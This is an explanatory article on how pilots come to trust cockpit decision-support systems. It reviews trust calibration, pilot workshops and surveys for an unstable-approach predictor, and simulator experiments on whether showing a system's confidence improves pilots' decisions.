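# Pilot trust in cockpit decision-support systems: what to display and how to design the override

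## What does it mean for a pilot to trust a cockpit assistant correctly?

A cockpit decision-support system, or assistant, gives pilots information or advice but does not move the controls. Airliners have carried such systems for decades. The best known is the ground proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's height and rate of descent with the terrain below and sounds "Pull up" when a collision is near. The pilot has to carry out the maneuver. Control automation moves the controls itself, as an autopilot does to hold the heading and altitude that the crew have selected.

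A cockpit assistant can improve safety only through the pilots' decisions, and only if they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. It has no effect if the crew ignore it, whereas an autopilot keeps flying the aircraft, rightly or wrongly, whether or not they pay attention to it.

Designers of assistants therefore have to decide what to display so that pilots can tell the two apart. They could show, for example, the system's confidence in its output, its reasons, the algorithm behind it or the time left before a predicted problem. They also have to decide whether to give pilots one control that disables the whole assistant. Both decisions depend on what it means to trust a machine, and researchers use the word "trust" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

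### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, so a pilot who acts on an assistant's output relies on it whether or not he or she trusts it.

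Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs about the automation to trust, then to intention, then to action. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Some operators rely on automation they don't trust. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, mostly about autopilots and flight management computers, and one answered, "I use automation but I don't trust it."

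A pilot's trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Calibrated trust in a poor system is low, so a designer who wants pilots to be well calibrated may have to accept that they will use the product less.

Overtrust tends to lead to misuse of automation, and distrust to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as over-reliance, which can produce lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each from outside aviation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.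 According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers did not consider how rare the condition was when they traded false alarms against missed events.

For a single piece of advice, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. Experimenters call accepting correct advice a "hit" and rejecting incorrect advice a "correct rejection".

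| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The pilot follows it** | Hit | Misuse |
| **The pilot rejects it** | Disuse | Correct rejection |

Anything that only makes pilots more willing to follow an assistant moves cases from the lower row to the upper row in both columns, so disuse falls and misuse rises. Better discrimination between right and wrong advice would move cases of right advice up and cases of wrong advice down. Some invented figures show how much these two changes can differ. Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice, 75 right and 25 wrong, and four pilots respond as follows.

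| Pilot | Hits | Misuse | Disuse | Correct rejections | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 60 pieces at random | 45 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 55 |
| Follows 80 pieces at random | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 65 |
| Follows all 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Follows 60 pieces, chosen well | 58 | 2 | 17 | 23 | 81 |

The first and last pilots follow the assistant equally often, yet one makes 26 more good decisions than the other. A measure of usage alone would miss this difference. The second pilot might be the first after a campaign to raise trust. This pilot makes ten more good decisions than the first, because most of the advice was right, but also follows five more pieces of wrong advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

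The same pattern appears in experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues report on two earlier studies in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of an automated recommender. People who saw more of the recommender's reasoning were more willing to agree with it in general. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, but the gain came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

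### Trust in the system and trust in one piece of advice

The pilot who follows all 100 pieces of advice may be perfectly calibrated in one sense. A pilot who knows only that the assistant is right three times out of four can do no better than follow it every time, provided that following wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting right advice. To do better, the pilot needs some sign of which pieces of advice are wrong, and even an exact figure for the assistant's overall reliability doesn't provide one.

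Lee and See call this finer kind of trust specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it differs between a system's functions or modes, and high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability, including those that come with a change of situation. Experienced pilots seem to develop both with control automation. One pilot who responded to Bhana never trusted the automation to level the aircraft off at a selected altitude. Another treated it "like a bad copilot" during mode changes, which are a common source of errors. These pilots had learned the automation's weak points over years on the same aircraft. A crew with a new assistant has no such experience, and a statistical model may fail in cases that a pilot would not find difficult.

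The alternative is to supply the missing information. Lee and See divide what a person can know about automation into its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how its algorithms work) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A past reliability figure describes performance and mostly supports trust in the system overall. An explanation of which flight data led to a particular alert describes process, and a pilot could check it against the instruments.

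People's own reports do not establish whether their trust is calibrated. Rehman (2026) points out in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that calibration is a relation between trust and a system's capability, so measuring it requires independent evidence of how the system performs. Rehman's own survey of 342 AI users in South Korea had no such evidence and recorded only whether people believed their trust was well placed. Similarly, pilots' opinions of displays are good evidence of what pilots would accept but much weaker evidence of what would improve their decisions.

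### Unstable approaches and go-arounds

An assistant that predicts unstable approaches raises all of these problems in practice. The EU-funded research project SafeTeam set out to develop one, and the SafeTeam Consortium's *D3.2 Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023) describes the plans.

During the last minutes of a flight, the crew slow the aircraft, extend the flaps and landing gear, and follow a set path down to the runway. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation* (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach as stable when the aircraft is correctly configured for landing, descends at a consistent rate on the correct path and keeps the proper speed and power, and the crew have completed all briefings and checklists. An approach outside these limits is unstable, and each airline sets its own figures for them. To give an idea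 of their size, SafeClouds.eu, the project that preceded SafeTeam, classed an approach as unstable, at the lowest of three severity levels, if the aircraft descended faster than 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds during the last 1,000 feet.

Crews have little time to prepare the aircraft for landing. The SafeTeam Consortium describes a typical sequence in which the landing gear comes down at about 2,000 feet, some six nautical miles from the runway, and the final flap setting follows between 1,200 and 1,500 feet. The approach should be stable by 1,000 feet, about three miles out, a height known as the stabilisation gate. If it is still unstable there, the crew should go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away, usually for a second attempt.

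Unstable approaches are uncommon, and crews seldom go around from them. The SafeTeam Consortium cite a rate of 3 to 5 percent from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation safety. The Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives about 4 percent, with crews going around in only about 3 percent of those cases. The SafeTeam Consortium also summarise a more recent count from flight recorders, with almost the same results. Of 79,766 approaches, 3,115 (3.91 percent) were unstable, and crews did not go around in 97.43 percent of those. They went around about 80 times, when the rules would have called for more than 3,000 go-arounds.

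These rates depend on where the limits are set. An earlier analysis of radar tracks at Newark airport, also in the SafeTeam Consortium's review, found that only 52.4 percent of approaches stayed stable from 1,000 feet to the runway. The consortium reasonably doubted the criteria behind that figure, which is far from what airlines find in their own recordings. A predictor trained on such labels would raise alerts about approaches that pilots had good reason to consider normal.

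Kaya and colleagues quote figures from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, showing that 61 percent of accidents from 2012 to 2016 happened during approach and landing, and that 16 percent of those involved an unstable approach. According to slides on ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, 48 percent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, follow an unstable approach. If 4 percent of all approaches are unstable, and if both figures describe the same kind of flying, an unstable approach is roughly twenty times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. The other 52 percent of excursions follow stable approaches, so even an assistant that predicted instability perfectly would not prevent them.

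The Flight Safety Foundation regards the failure to go around as the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but it acknowledges on the page for its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that go-arounds have risks too. Both errors in the four-cell table can therefore be harmful. A pilot who rejects a correct prediction may land from an approach they should have abandoned, while one who follows a false prediction may make a needless go-around, which uses fuel and time and adds some risk.

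### From prediction to alert

Some existing assistants respond to approaches that have already become unstable. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, Honeywell's SmartLanding gives a spoken callout between 950 and 450 feet if the aircraft is too high, too fast or wrongly configured, and a spoken "Unstable" warning if the fault persists below 450 feet. SafeTeam's assistant is meant to help earlier, before the gate, when the crew can still correct the approach or at least prepare to go around. It belongs to level 1B, "human assistance", in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scheme, which means that the automation supports a decision and the pilot keeps full authority.

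The predictor behind it is a machine-learning model, so engineers fit it to past flights instead of writing its rules by hand. They take recordings of many thousands of approaches, mark each as stable or unstable according to set limits, and train the model to predict that label from data recorded earlier in the approach. The inputs include airspeed, altitude, rate of descent, deviation from the radio beams that lead to the runway, flap position, the aircraft's mass and the airport's weather report. The model classifies each approach as one that will or will not become unstable. Models of this type usually compute a score and convert it to a yes or no at a threshold the designers choose, so a display could show the score, the yes or no, or both. SafeClouds.eu built two versions. One makes a single prediction four nautical miles from the runway, about 30 seconds before instability typically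 sets in, and the other updates its prediction continuously and is meant to give 30 to 60 seconds' notice. SafeTeam plans to add the factors that contributed to the prediction.

Predictions are harder to place in the four-cell table than other advice. If a crew notice that they are too fast and slow down in time to be stable at the gate, a prediction of instability will look false afterwards, even though it was sound when the model made it. The SafeTeam Consortium suggest that this explains some of the apparent false positives in SafeClouds.eu's results. The absence of an alert is also a kind of advice. A pilot who takes it as proof that all is well, and so checks the speed less often, is misusing the assistant.

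A prediction that reaches the pilots as an alert has to fit into an existing order. Certification rules for large aeroplanes distinguish three levels:

- A warning, shown in red, requires the crew to notice at once and to act at once.
- A caution, in amber or yellow, requires them to notice at once and to act soon afterwards.
- An advisory alert makes them aware of a condition that may need action later.

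The SafeTeam Consortium's design principles state that an assistant's colours and sound levels should match the severity and urgency of the situation, and that its messages should not hide or drown out more important information.

The message could appear in several places. Each pilot has a primary flight display directly ahead, with an artificial horizon in the middle and speed, altitude and rate of descent around it. A navigation display next to it maps the route and surroundings. On Airbus aircraft, a central screen, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), lists faults and the actions they require, and a system display below it shows the state of the engines, hydraulics and other equipment. Alerts can also be speech, other sounds or vibration, such as the shaking of the control column that warns of a stall. Airbus's runway overrun warning recalculates the stopping distance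 eight times a second and, if the runway looks too short, alerts the crew by voice and on the primary flight display.

During an approach, the pilot flying mainly watches the primary flight display, while the other pilot divides attention between the navigation display, the radio, and the flaps and gear. Both are busy, and the SafeTeam Consortium warns that any added information has to be weighed against overload, confusion and distraction. Reading an explanation that would help a pilot judge an alert therefore uses some of the half-minute the pilot has to act on it.

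## What do pilots say they want to be shown?

The pilots SafeTeam consulted wanted its assistant to name the flight parameter that was going wrong. They did not want to see the assistant's confidence or the name of its algorithm during the approach. Pilots in a German interview study gave similar answers about an assistant for choosing a diversion airport. A larger survey seems at first to contradict these answers. None of the pilots in either set of interviews had yet flown with the system they were asked about, so they were predicting what would help them.

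### The SafeTeam workshops and questionnaire

SafeTeam held six workshops between 27 April and 26 May 2023, three in person and three by video call. Four lasted two hours, one lasted a day and one lasted a day and a half. In most of them, two researchers interviewed one to three pilots or other airline staff. The fifth was an internal meeting of project partners, including the Turkish airline Pegasus.

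The interviewers asked what good or harm a prediction tool might do, how it would fit into an approach and what it should display. For the display, they offered three options: a plain statement, a probability or the factors behind the prediction. They then rewrote the answers as short requirements ("As a pilot, I want ...") and kept both versions where pilots contradicted each other. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, they opened every session with a general discussion to leave room for fresh ideas, but they also added the results of each workshop to the presentations for the next. Agreement between the later workshops is therefore not fully independent evidence.

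Five people also answered a long questionnaire about the display. Three were airline captains with more than 5,000 flying hours, one flew commercial helicopters, and one was a flight-test engineer with a private pilot's licence and about 250 hours. Three of the five worked for Pegasus, and two for the UK Civil Aviation Authority or its advisory arm, CAA International. Pegasus and CAA International were in the consortium developing the assistant.

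### Confidence, algorithms and numbers

Respondents did not want information about the assistant's algorithms to appear next to its alerts in flight. The published summary of their answers reads "No additional info" and gives the algorithm used and the assistant's confidence as examples of what to leave out. The respondents regarded them as clutter. Both examples came from the researchers' question, which also listed the time until the approach became unstable.

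| Suggested in the question | Answer in the summary |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty or confidence | Do not show it in flight |
| Algorithm used | Do not show it in flight |
| Number of occurrences | No specific answer |
| Time until unstable or stable | Respondents disagreed about spoken countdowns |
| Likelihood or degree of instability | No specific answer, but severe cases should get a stronger alert |

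Workshop participants also objected to numbers. According to the notes, they ruled out percentages on 28 April and 12 May, and asked for "No text, No number" on 15 May. The reason given on 12 May was that pilots would find figures complicated to interpret.

In one entry in the SafeTeam Consortium's final list of requirements, however, a pilot asks for the probability of an unstable approach on the primary flight display. The entry cites two workshop requests as its origin, but neither mentions a probability. One was for a sign of whether the approach is getting more or less stable, and the other was for a central position on the display. Both came from workshops whose participants rejected percentages. A separate entry attributes the wish for no numbers to all the pilots, including the one who asks for the probability. A designer could satisfy both entries only by showing the probability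 without digits.

Some participants proposed ways to do this. The artificial horizon or aircraft symbol could change from blue through yellow to red, the primary flight display could have a coloured glow around it, like the backlight behind some televisions, or a bar at the display's edge could show a value from 0 to 1. The participants on 15 May also described a traffic light that would be green while the predicted risk was below a threshold, yellow above it, and red once the approach was too unstable to correct.

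A traffic light still shows the assistant's confidence, but only roughly. If yellow began at 50 percent, predictions of 55 and 85 percent would look the same. The pilots accepted this loss of detail for a display they could read at a glance.

The questionnaire respondents were stricter about colour. They wanted only the standard cockpit colours and nothing that required interpretation, which seems to exclude a gradual change from blue to red. They rejected confidence as a separate item to read, but accepted alerts that depended on it. They chose alert levels for situations that the researchers had defined partly by probability, such as an unstable approach expected soon with more than 90 percent certainty.

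### The parameter at fault

The respondents' favourite spoken message was "Unstable - Airspeed Low", or the shorter "Unstable - Airspeed". They also thought it would be useful for the display to highlight the parameter, draw a box around it or change its colour. The SafeTeam Consortium left the choice between these to later tests.

The pilot learns from such a message what to correct and in which direction, and can check it against the speed scale in a second or so. The message also resembles the callouts that the pilot who is not flying already makes about deviations during an approach. Several workshop participants said that a copilot may hesitate to correct a captain, and that the pilot flying may take offence. They hoped that an automated callout would seem more objective.

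The three-word phrase suits a fault that already exists better than one the assistant predicts. Two or three miles before the stabilisation gate, the assistant may base a prediction on several values that are each within limits, such as a slightly high speed, a tailwind and a late flap setting, and three words can't describe that combination.

The researchers had suggested this message as well. Their questionnaire listed eight sounds and spoken messages, including this one almost word for word, and asked respondents to rate how much each would help and how much it would add to workload or confusion. The respondents preferred this message to the alternatives, but the summary gives no scores to show by how much.

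At the 27 April workshop, participants said it would be helpful to know the possible reasons for an unstable approach. Those at the 12 May workshop wanted the reasons only when it was not obvious what was going wrong. On 15 May, participants wanted the assistant to separate external causes, which pilots cannot influence, from the rest. This would be useful because a crew can correct their own speed, but may have to go around if the cause is the wind.

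Participants disagreed about whether the assistant should also tell them what to do. On 27 April they wanted no instructions, because they thought a pilot should know how to stabilise an aircraft and might come to rely on the help. On 12 May they wanted to know the latest point at which they could extend the landing gear or the speed brakes. The final list includes such guidance as an option.

### Signs of failure and a record for later

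Pilots also wanted to know whether the assistant was working. When interviewers asked on 27 April how it should behave on an approach unlike those in its training data, the answer was that it should show whether it was active. On 26 May participants wondered whether it should normally stay silent, and how the crew would then learn of a fault. One suggestion was an "AI" label among the autopilot modes at the top of the primary flight display. Questionnaire respondents preferred the ECAM, the central screen that already lists faults in other systems.

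The request to be shown whether the assistant is running has a stronger basis than most of the others. If the assistant is silent whenever an approach looks stable, the crew cannot tell whether silence means that the approach is good or that the assistant has failed. They may then monitor less carefully because they are relying on a system that is not running. An "inactive" sign on an unfamiliar type of approach is also a simple confidence display. It has only two states, but it shows the crew when they should not rely on the assistant at all.

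The pilots' objection to detail applied to the approach, when they are busy. For afterwards, the questionnaire respondents asked for a record of alerts and decisions and a way to replay the situation. The SafeTeam Consortium's final list is much longer. It would have the assistant store:

- the probability of each predicted unstable approach and how far ahead the prediction looked
- the parameters that caused it
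- the algorithms used and their confidence
- the alerts that the crew saw, and any that the system withheld
- what the pilots did, including muting or overriding the assistant

It is unclear how much of this detail came from pilots. The consortium's design principles contain similar requirements, but they draw on published research and expert advice as well as on pilots. Under these principles, people with no knowledge of machine learning should also be able to understand the explanations.

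A record of this kind could improve trust calibration over time. An airline could check whether approaches with a predicted risk of 80 percent became unstable about 80 percent of the time, and pilots could learn on which runways or in what weather the assistant tends to be wrong. It would help a crew responding to an alert only through what they remembered from earlier flights.

### Countdowns and the return to stability

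Respondents disagreed most clearly about spoken countdowns such as "Unstable in 30 seconds". The three from Pegasus strongly approved and the other two strongly disapproved. The summary does not link employers to occupations, but the Pegasus respondents may well have been the three airline captains. If so, the captains wanted the countdown, and the helicopter pilot and the engineer did not. The split could equally reflect the habits of one airline, and five answers are too few to tell.

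They were also divided over whether the assistant should announce that an approach had become stable again. Some wanted a brief message, perhaps in blue, to confirm that their correction had worked. Others wanted the alert just to disappear, to avoid information overload. Yet all five chose "advisory" when the researchers asked which alert level suited a return to stability. Asking which level suits a message encourages people to accept the message, even if they would prefer none.

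The two groups disagreed about sound. The participants on 12 May complained that too many systems were already talking and beeping, and wanted a purely visual display. The questionnaire respondents expected spoken alerts to be very useful if they were short, fitted in with other alerts and could be muted. Both groups disliked vibration, although one respondent suggested trying a buzz in the pedals.

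Even unanimous answers from five people are weak evidence about pilots in general. If only 55 percent of all pilots held a certain view, five pilots chosen at random would all hold it about one time in twenty. SafeTeam's respondents were not a random sample, and two of them were not airline pilots.

### Reluctance to judge each piece of advice

Another group of researchers asked pilots about diversions, in which a crew land somewhere other than the planned destination. Crews usually have longer to decide on a diversion than to respond to an unstable approach, so we might expect them to want more explanation. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with three pilots, and *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight. The eight appear to include the first three, because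 the same quotations occur in both papers, so the two should count as one study.

Seven of the eight pilots flew for German airlines, and the other had a fighter background and also test-flew passenger aircraft. In video calls of about two hours, the researchers demonstrated two mock-ups, using the case of a passenger having a heart attack. The first mock-up ranked nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set, such as flying time and distance to a hospital. The second marked individual facts that deserved attention, such as a storm on the route, without recommending an airport. It explained each fact when the pilot clicked on it.

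The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone that the system did not account for. Most disliked the premise. Seven of the eight said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to consider whether it was right while they were deciding. One said of a system that needed such checking, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself."

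The same pilots did not plan to trust the system blindly. Six said they would double-check its output, five said they would make their own decision before consulting it, and five mentioned the danger of relying on it too much. Zhang and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by saying that pilots want to fit the tool into their own thinking, much as they would use a colleague's remarks, and do not want their main task to be questioning whether it is correct. The researchers therefore recommend controls that let pilots steer the system, and continuous use in normal flight so that crews already know it when an emergency begins.

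This is a reasonable account of what the pilots said, but pilots still need to judge individual pieces of advice. Storath and colleagues describe the pilots' demand as "guaranteed trustworthiness", which no statistical predictor can offer, so pilots who never question a predictor will sometimes misuse it. Forming their own view first gives pilots a reason to look again when the system disagrees, but it takes time that a crew on an unstable approach may not have.

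The diversion pilots did want reasons, and five of the eight stressed transparency, but none asked how the system worked inside. One wanted to know whether the data were new or half a day old, and another wanted each hint linked to its source. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes similar requests from seven airline pilots in earlier interviews about an advisory system at the German Aerospace Center. They wanted to see the criteria the system used to evaluate their options and how up to date its data were. A pilot can check all of these things, as with "Airspeed Low".

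The ranking mock-up coloured a cell green when an airport met a criterion. Of the first three pilots, one feared that so much green would lead to overtrust, and another said that it would give him a "good feeling" about his choice. A green light on SafeTeam's unstable-approach assistant could reassure a crew in the same way when the prediction was wrong.

The diversion study also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. After three interviews, Storath and colleagues reported that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints to the ranking. After all eight, two pilots preferred the hints and five preferred the ranking, mainly because it was less cluttered and made good options easier to see. Five said they would like a combination of the two.

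### A survey of 220 pilots

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey with a much larger sample, open from November 2024 to August 2025. Of the 220 participants, 41 percent were airline captains, 34 percent first officers and 12 percent flight instructors. The questions were about trust in AI on the flight deck generally, not any particular display. The table combines "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and rounds the results.

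| Question | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| How confident are you that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| How important is it to understand how AI systems make decisions? | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| How important is training on the specific AI system? | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| How important is it to be able to override AI decisions and stay informed and engaged? | 93% | 6% | 1% |
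| How confident are you in the safety and reliability of AI systems? | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would you trust AI to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would you trust an AI decision as much as a human one? | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| Do you see a clear distinction between automation and AI? | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Several percentages in the text of the paper are much higher than these. Miller and colleagues write that 73 percent of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions and that 71 percent believe in its safety and reliability, but both figures include neutral answers. Only about a third of the pilots expressed confidence on each point, and more than a quarter expressed a lack of confidence. The paper leaves neutral answers out of its figure for trust in AI to assist with pilot tasks, so that figure can't be compared with the other two.

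In the survey, 79 percent of participants considered it important to understand how AI makes decisions, while SafeTeam's respondents did not want to see the algorithm. Both can be true, because pilots can value understanding without wanting to acquire it during an approach. SafeTeam's respondents wanted an assistant that instructors could easily explain in ground school, and 83 percent of the survey participants considered training on the specific system important. "How AI systems make decisions" could also mean the reasons for a particular decision, which the diversion pilots asked for. The survey supports teaching pilots how an assistant works, but provides no evidence about whether to show its algorithm or confidence in flight.

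The question with the highest agreement combines two wishes, to override the AI's decisions and to stay informed, so the answers do not show which one pilots cared about. SafeTeam asked a separate question about switching off the entire assistant, which is different from rejecting a decision.

It is also unclear what participants had in mind when they answered. The survey's introduction gave ground proximity warnings as an example of simple AI, and a pilot thinking of that familiar system might express more trust than one imagining an automated copilot. The 39 percent who did not report a clear distinction between automation and AI may have been judging both. A random sample of 220 would have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points, but Miller and colleagues do not say how they recruited participants, and pilots with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

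### Preferences before use

Pilots know how busy an approach is, so their warnings about clutter should be taken seriously, but these pilots had not used the displays they were judging. SafeTeam's respondents rated messages from a written list, two years before the project's simulator trial. The pilots in the diversion study watched a demonstration but could not operate the mock-ups, and they disagreed about which would be faster under time pressure. Five of them praised being able to plan ahead during normal flight. Only the design with hints offered this, and Zhang and colleagues think most of the pilots did not notice the difference.

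Ternus had 18 pilots use an advisory system in an Airbus A320 simulator and gave one group more detailed explanations than the other. In the second of two sessions, the pilots given more detail were more satisfied that they had enough information to trust the system adequately. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness did not otherwise differ significantly between the groups, but a study this small could have missed a moderate effect. Getting the reasons they ask for may therefore make pilots feel better informed without changing how much they trust the system.

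## Does showing the system's confidence help pilots decide when to follow it?

In one simulator experiment, pilots who saw a decision aid's confidence made better decisions than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In a later experiment with students, showing confidence made no overall difference. The results likely differed because of how often the low-confidence advice was wrong and how well people could check it themselves. The pilots SafeTeam consulted rejected the display of percentages in flight, so designers also need to know whether a simpler display would keep the benefit.

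### Overall reliability and confidence in a single case

A confidence value for each piece of advice, unlike an overall reliability figure, could help a pilot identify wrong advice. How much it helps depends on how low the values go. The table shows two hypothetical assistants, each right 75 times out of 100.

| | Confidence shown | Pieces of advice | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 90% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
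| | 15% | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| **Assistant B** | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Suppose that a pilot has two options and no other information, and that misuse and disuse are equally harmful. A pilot who follows assistant A only when it shows 90 percent makes 89 good decisions, compared with 75 for one who always follows it. The same rule with assistant B gives only 65 good decisions, because the pilot rejects 30 correct recommendations to avoid 20 wrong ones. Even when assistant B shows 60 percent, its advice is more likely to be right than wrong, so the pilot should still follow it.

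Confidence could also help a user of assistant B by showing when to look more closely. Tatasciore and colleagues draw on theories of monitoring which hold that people examine information more carefully when they expect it to be useful. A thorough check would find an error in two out of five pieces of advice given at 60 percent confidence, but in only one out of ten at 90 percent. To do this check, the pilot needs time and something to compare the advice with.

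### The icing experiment

The best evidence for showing pilots a system's confidence comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). The aid in this study used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Ice can cause either the wing or the tailplane to stall. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a wing stall and raise it to recover from a tail stall, so a wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

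In an earlier experiment with an icing aid, Sarter found that accurate information helped pilots handle ice better, but inaccurate information made them handle it worse than in the baseline condition. The harm was greatest when the icing conditions were unfamiliar, and when the display gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's state.

McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with a decision aid in a motion-base simulator. According to Price's *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (2012), 15 pilots knew only that the aid was right 70 percent of the time, while the other 15 saw its confidence for the current task and the previous four. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the aid was right in 89 percent of cases when this display showed high confidence and in 25 percent when it showed low confidence.

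The pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more closely. Price reports that the pilots without the display made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, especially when their workload was high.

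The stalls are stronger evidence than the accuracy estimates, because a better understanding of a system doesn't always lead people to use it better. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

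The confidence display also had a drawback. Many pilots told McGuirl and Sarter that they always rejected low-confidence advice, so they rejected it even when it was right. This was a sensible rule of thumb, because low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four. The pilots were in the same position as someone using assistant A.

It is less clear how much attention the display took. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and all of them missed it, with or without the confidence display. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that when everyone fails a task, the results can't show whether a display made it harder.

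Designers of other assistants can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. The display combined current confidence with recent history, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. The experiment also tested a favourable case, in which the displayed confidence was a good guide to the aid's accuracy.

### An experiment with no overall benefit

Tatasciore and colleagues tested 131 undergraduates, average age 20, on a simulated military task. On each of 200 missions, the students compared two uncrewed vehicles on travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and chose one. An automated recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept its suggestion or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

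Sixty-seven of the students saw the recommender's advice labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that the labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and each label appeared on half the missions. The recommender's accuracy matched both figures, so it performed exactly like assistant B. The other 64 saw no confidence information.

The experiment also varied transparency. In one half of the session, students saw only the weight the recommender gave each criterion. In the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students could then notice, for example, if it had left out a condition shown on the map.

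| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Less transparency** | | |
| No confidence shown | 85% | 72% |
| Confidence shown | 87% | 72% |
| **More transparency** | | |
| No confidence shown | 91% | 73% |
| Confidence shown | 91% | 73% |
| **By confidence label** | | |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

With more transparency, the students were better at telling right advice from wrong, reached correct decisions faster and rated their workload lower. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from following more of the right advice. Showing the system's confidence had no significant overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust.

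The students were less willing to follow advice marked "somewhat confident", so they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Their correct decisions also took longer, averaging 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3 seconds when the label was "highly confident". *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) similarly found that when a decision aid for breast cancer showed low confidence, users agreed with it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis.

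Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that showing students both the recommender's confidence and its reasoning helped more than showing either alone. They had expected low confidence to prompt students to examine the reasoning.

### Why the results differ

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice was mostly wrong in the icing experiment but mostly right in their own. Pilots in the icing experiment could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, whereas the students in Tatasciore's experiment would have lost accuracy by doing so.

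The students were also good at the task without help, which left the confidence labels little room to improve their accuracy. In practice missions without the recommender, they chose the right vehicle 82 to 84 percent of the time, more often than the recommender did. As a rough calculation, suppose a student is right 83 percent of the time and makes errors unrelated to the recommender's. Without the labels, the student does best by ignoring the recommender. With them, the student does best by following only "highly confident" advice, which is right 90 percent of the time. Even perfect use of the labels would raise accuracy only from 83 to 86.5 percent. The actual averages were about 84 percent without the labels and 85 percent with them.

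Workload may also affect whether showing confidence helps. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed better with alarms that showed several levels of likelihood than with simple on-off alarms, and note that these people also had a second task to do. People who have no time to check advice may depend more on its stated confidence. If so, confidence displays would be more useful on an approach, when both pilots are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues offer these explanations but did not test them, and the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the participants' expertise.

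Other studies show that people change their behaviour with the displayed confidence, even if the effect on their accuracy is unclear. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students saw radar images for one second each and reported whether an enemy target was present. An aid showed 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched how often one was. With clear images, the students reported a target in 77, 52 and 34 percent of cases, so they followed the aid's confidence closely. When there was no target, however, they reported one 63 percent of the time if the aid showed 75 percent confidence, compared with 36 percent when they had no aid.

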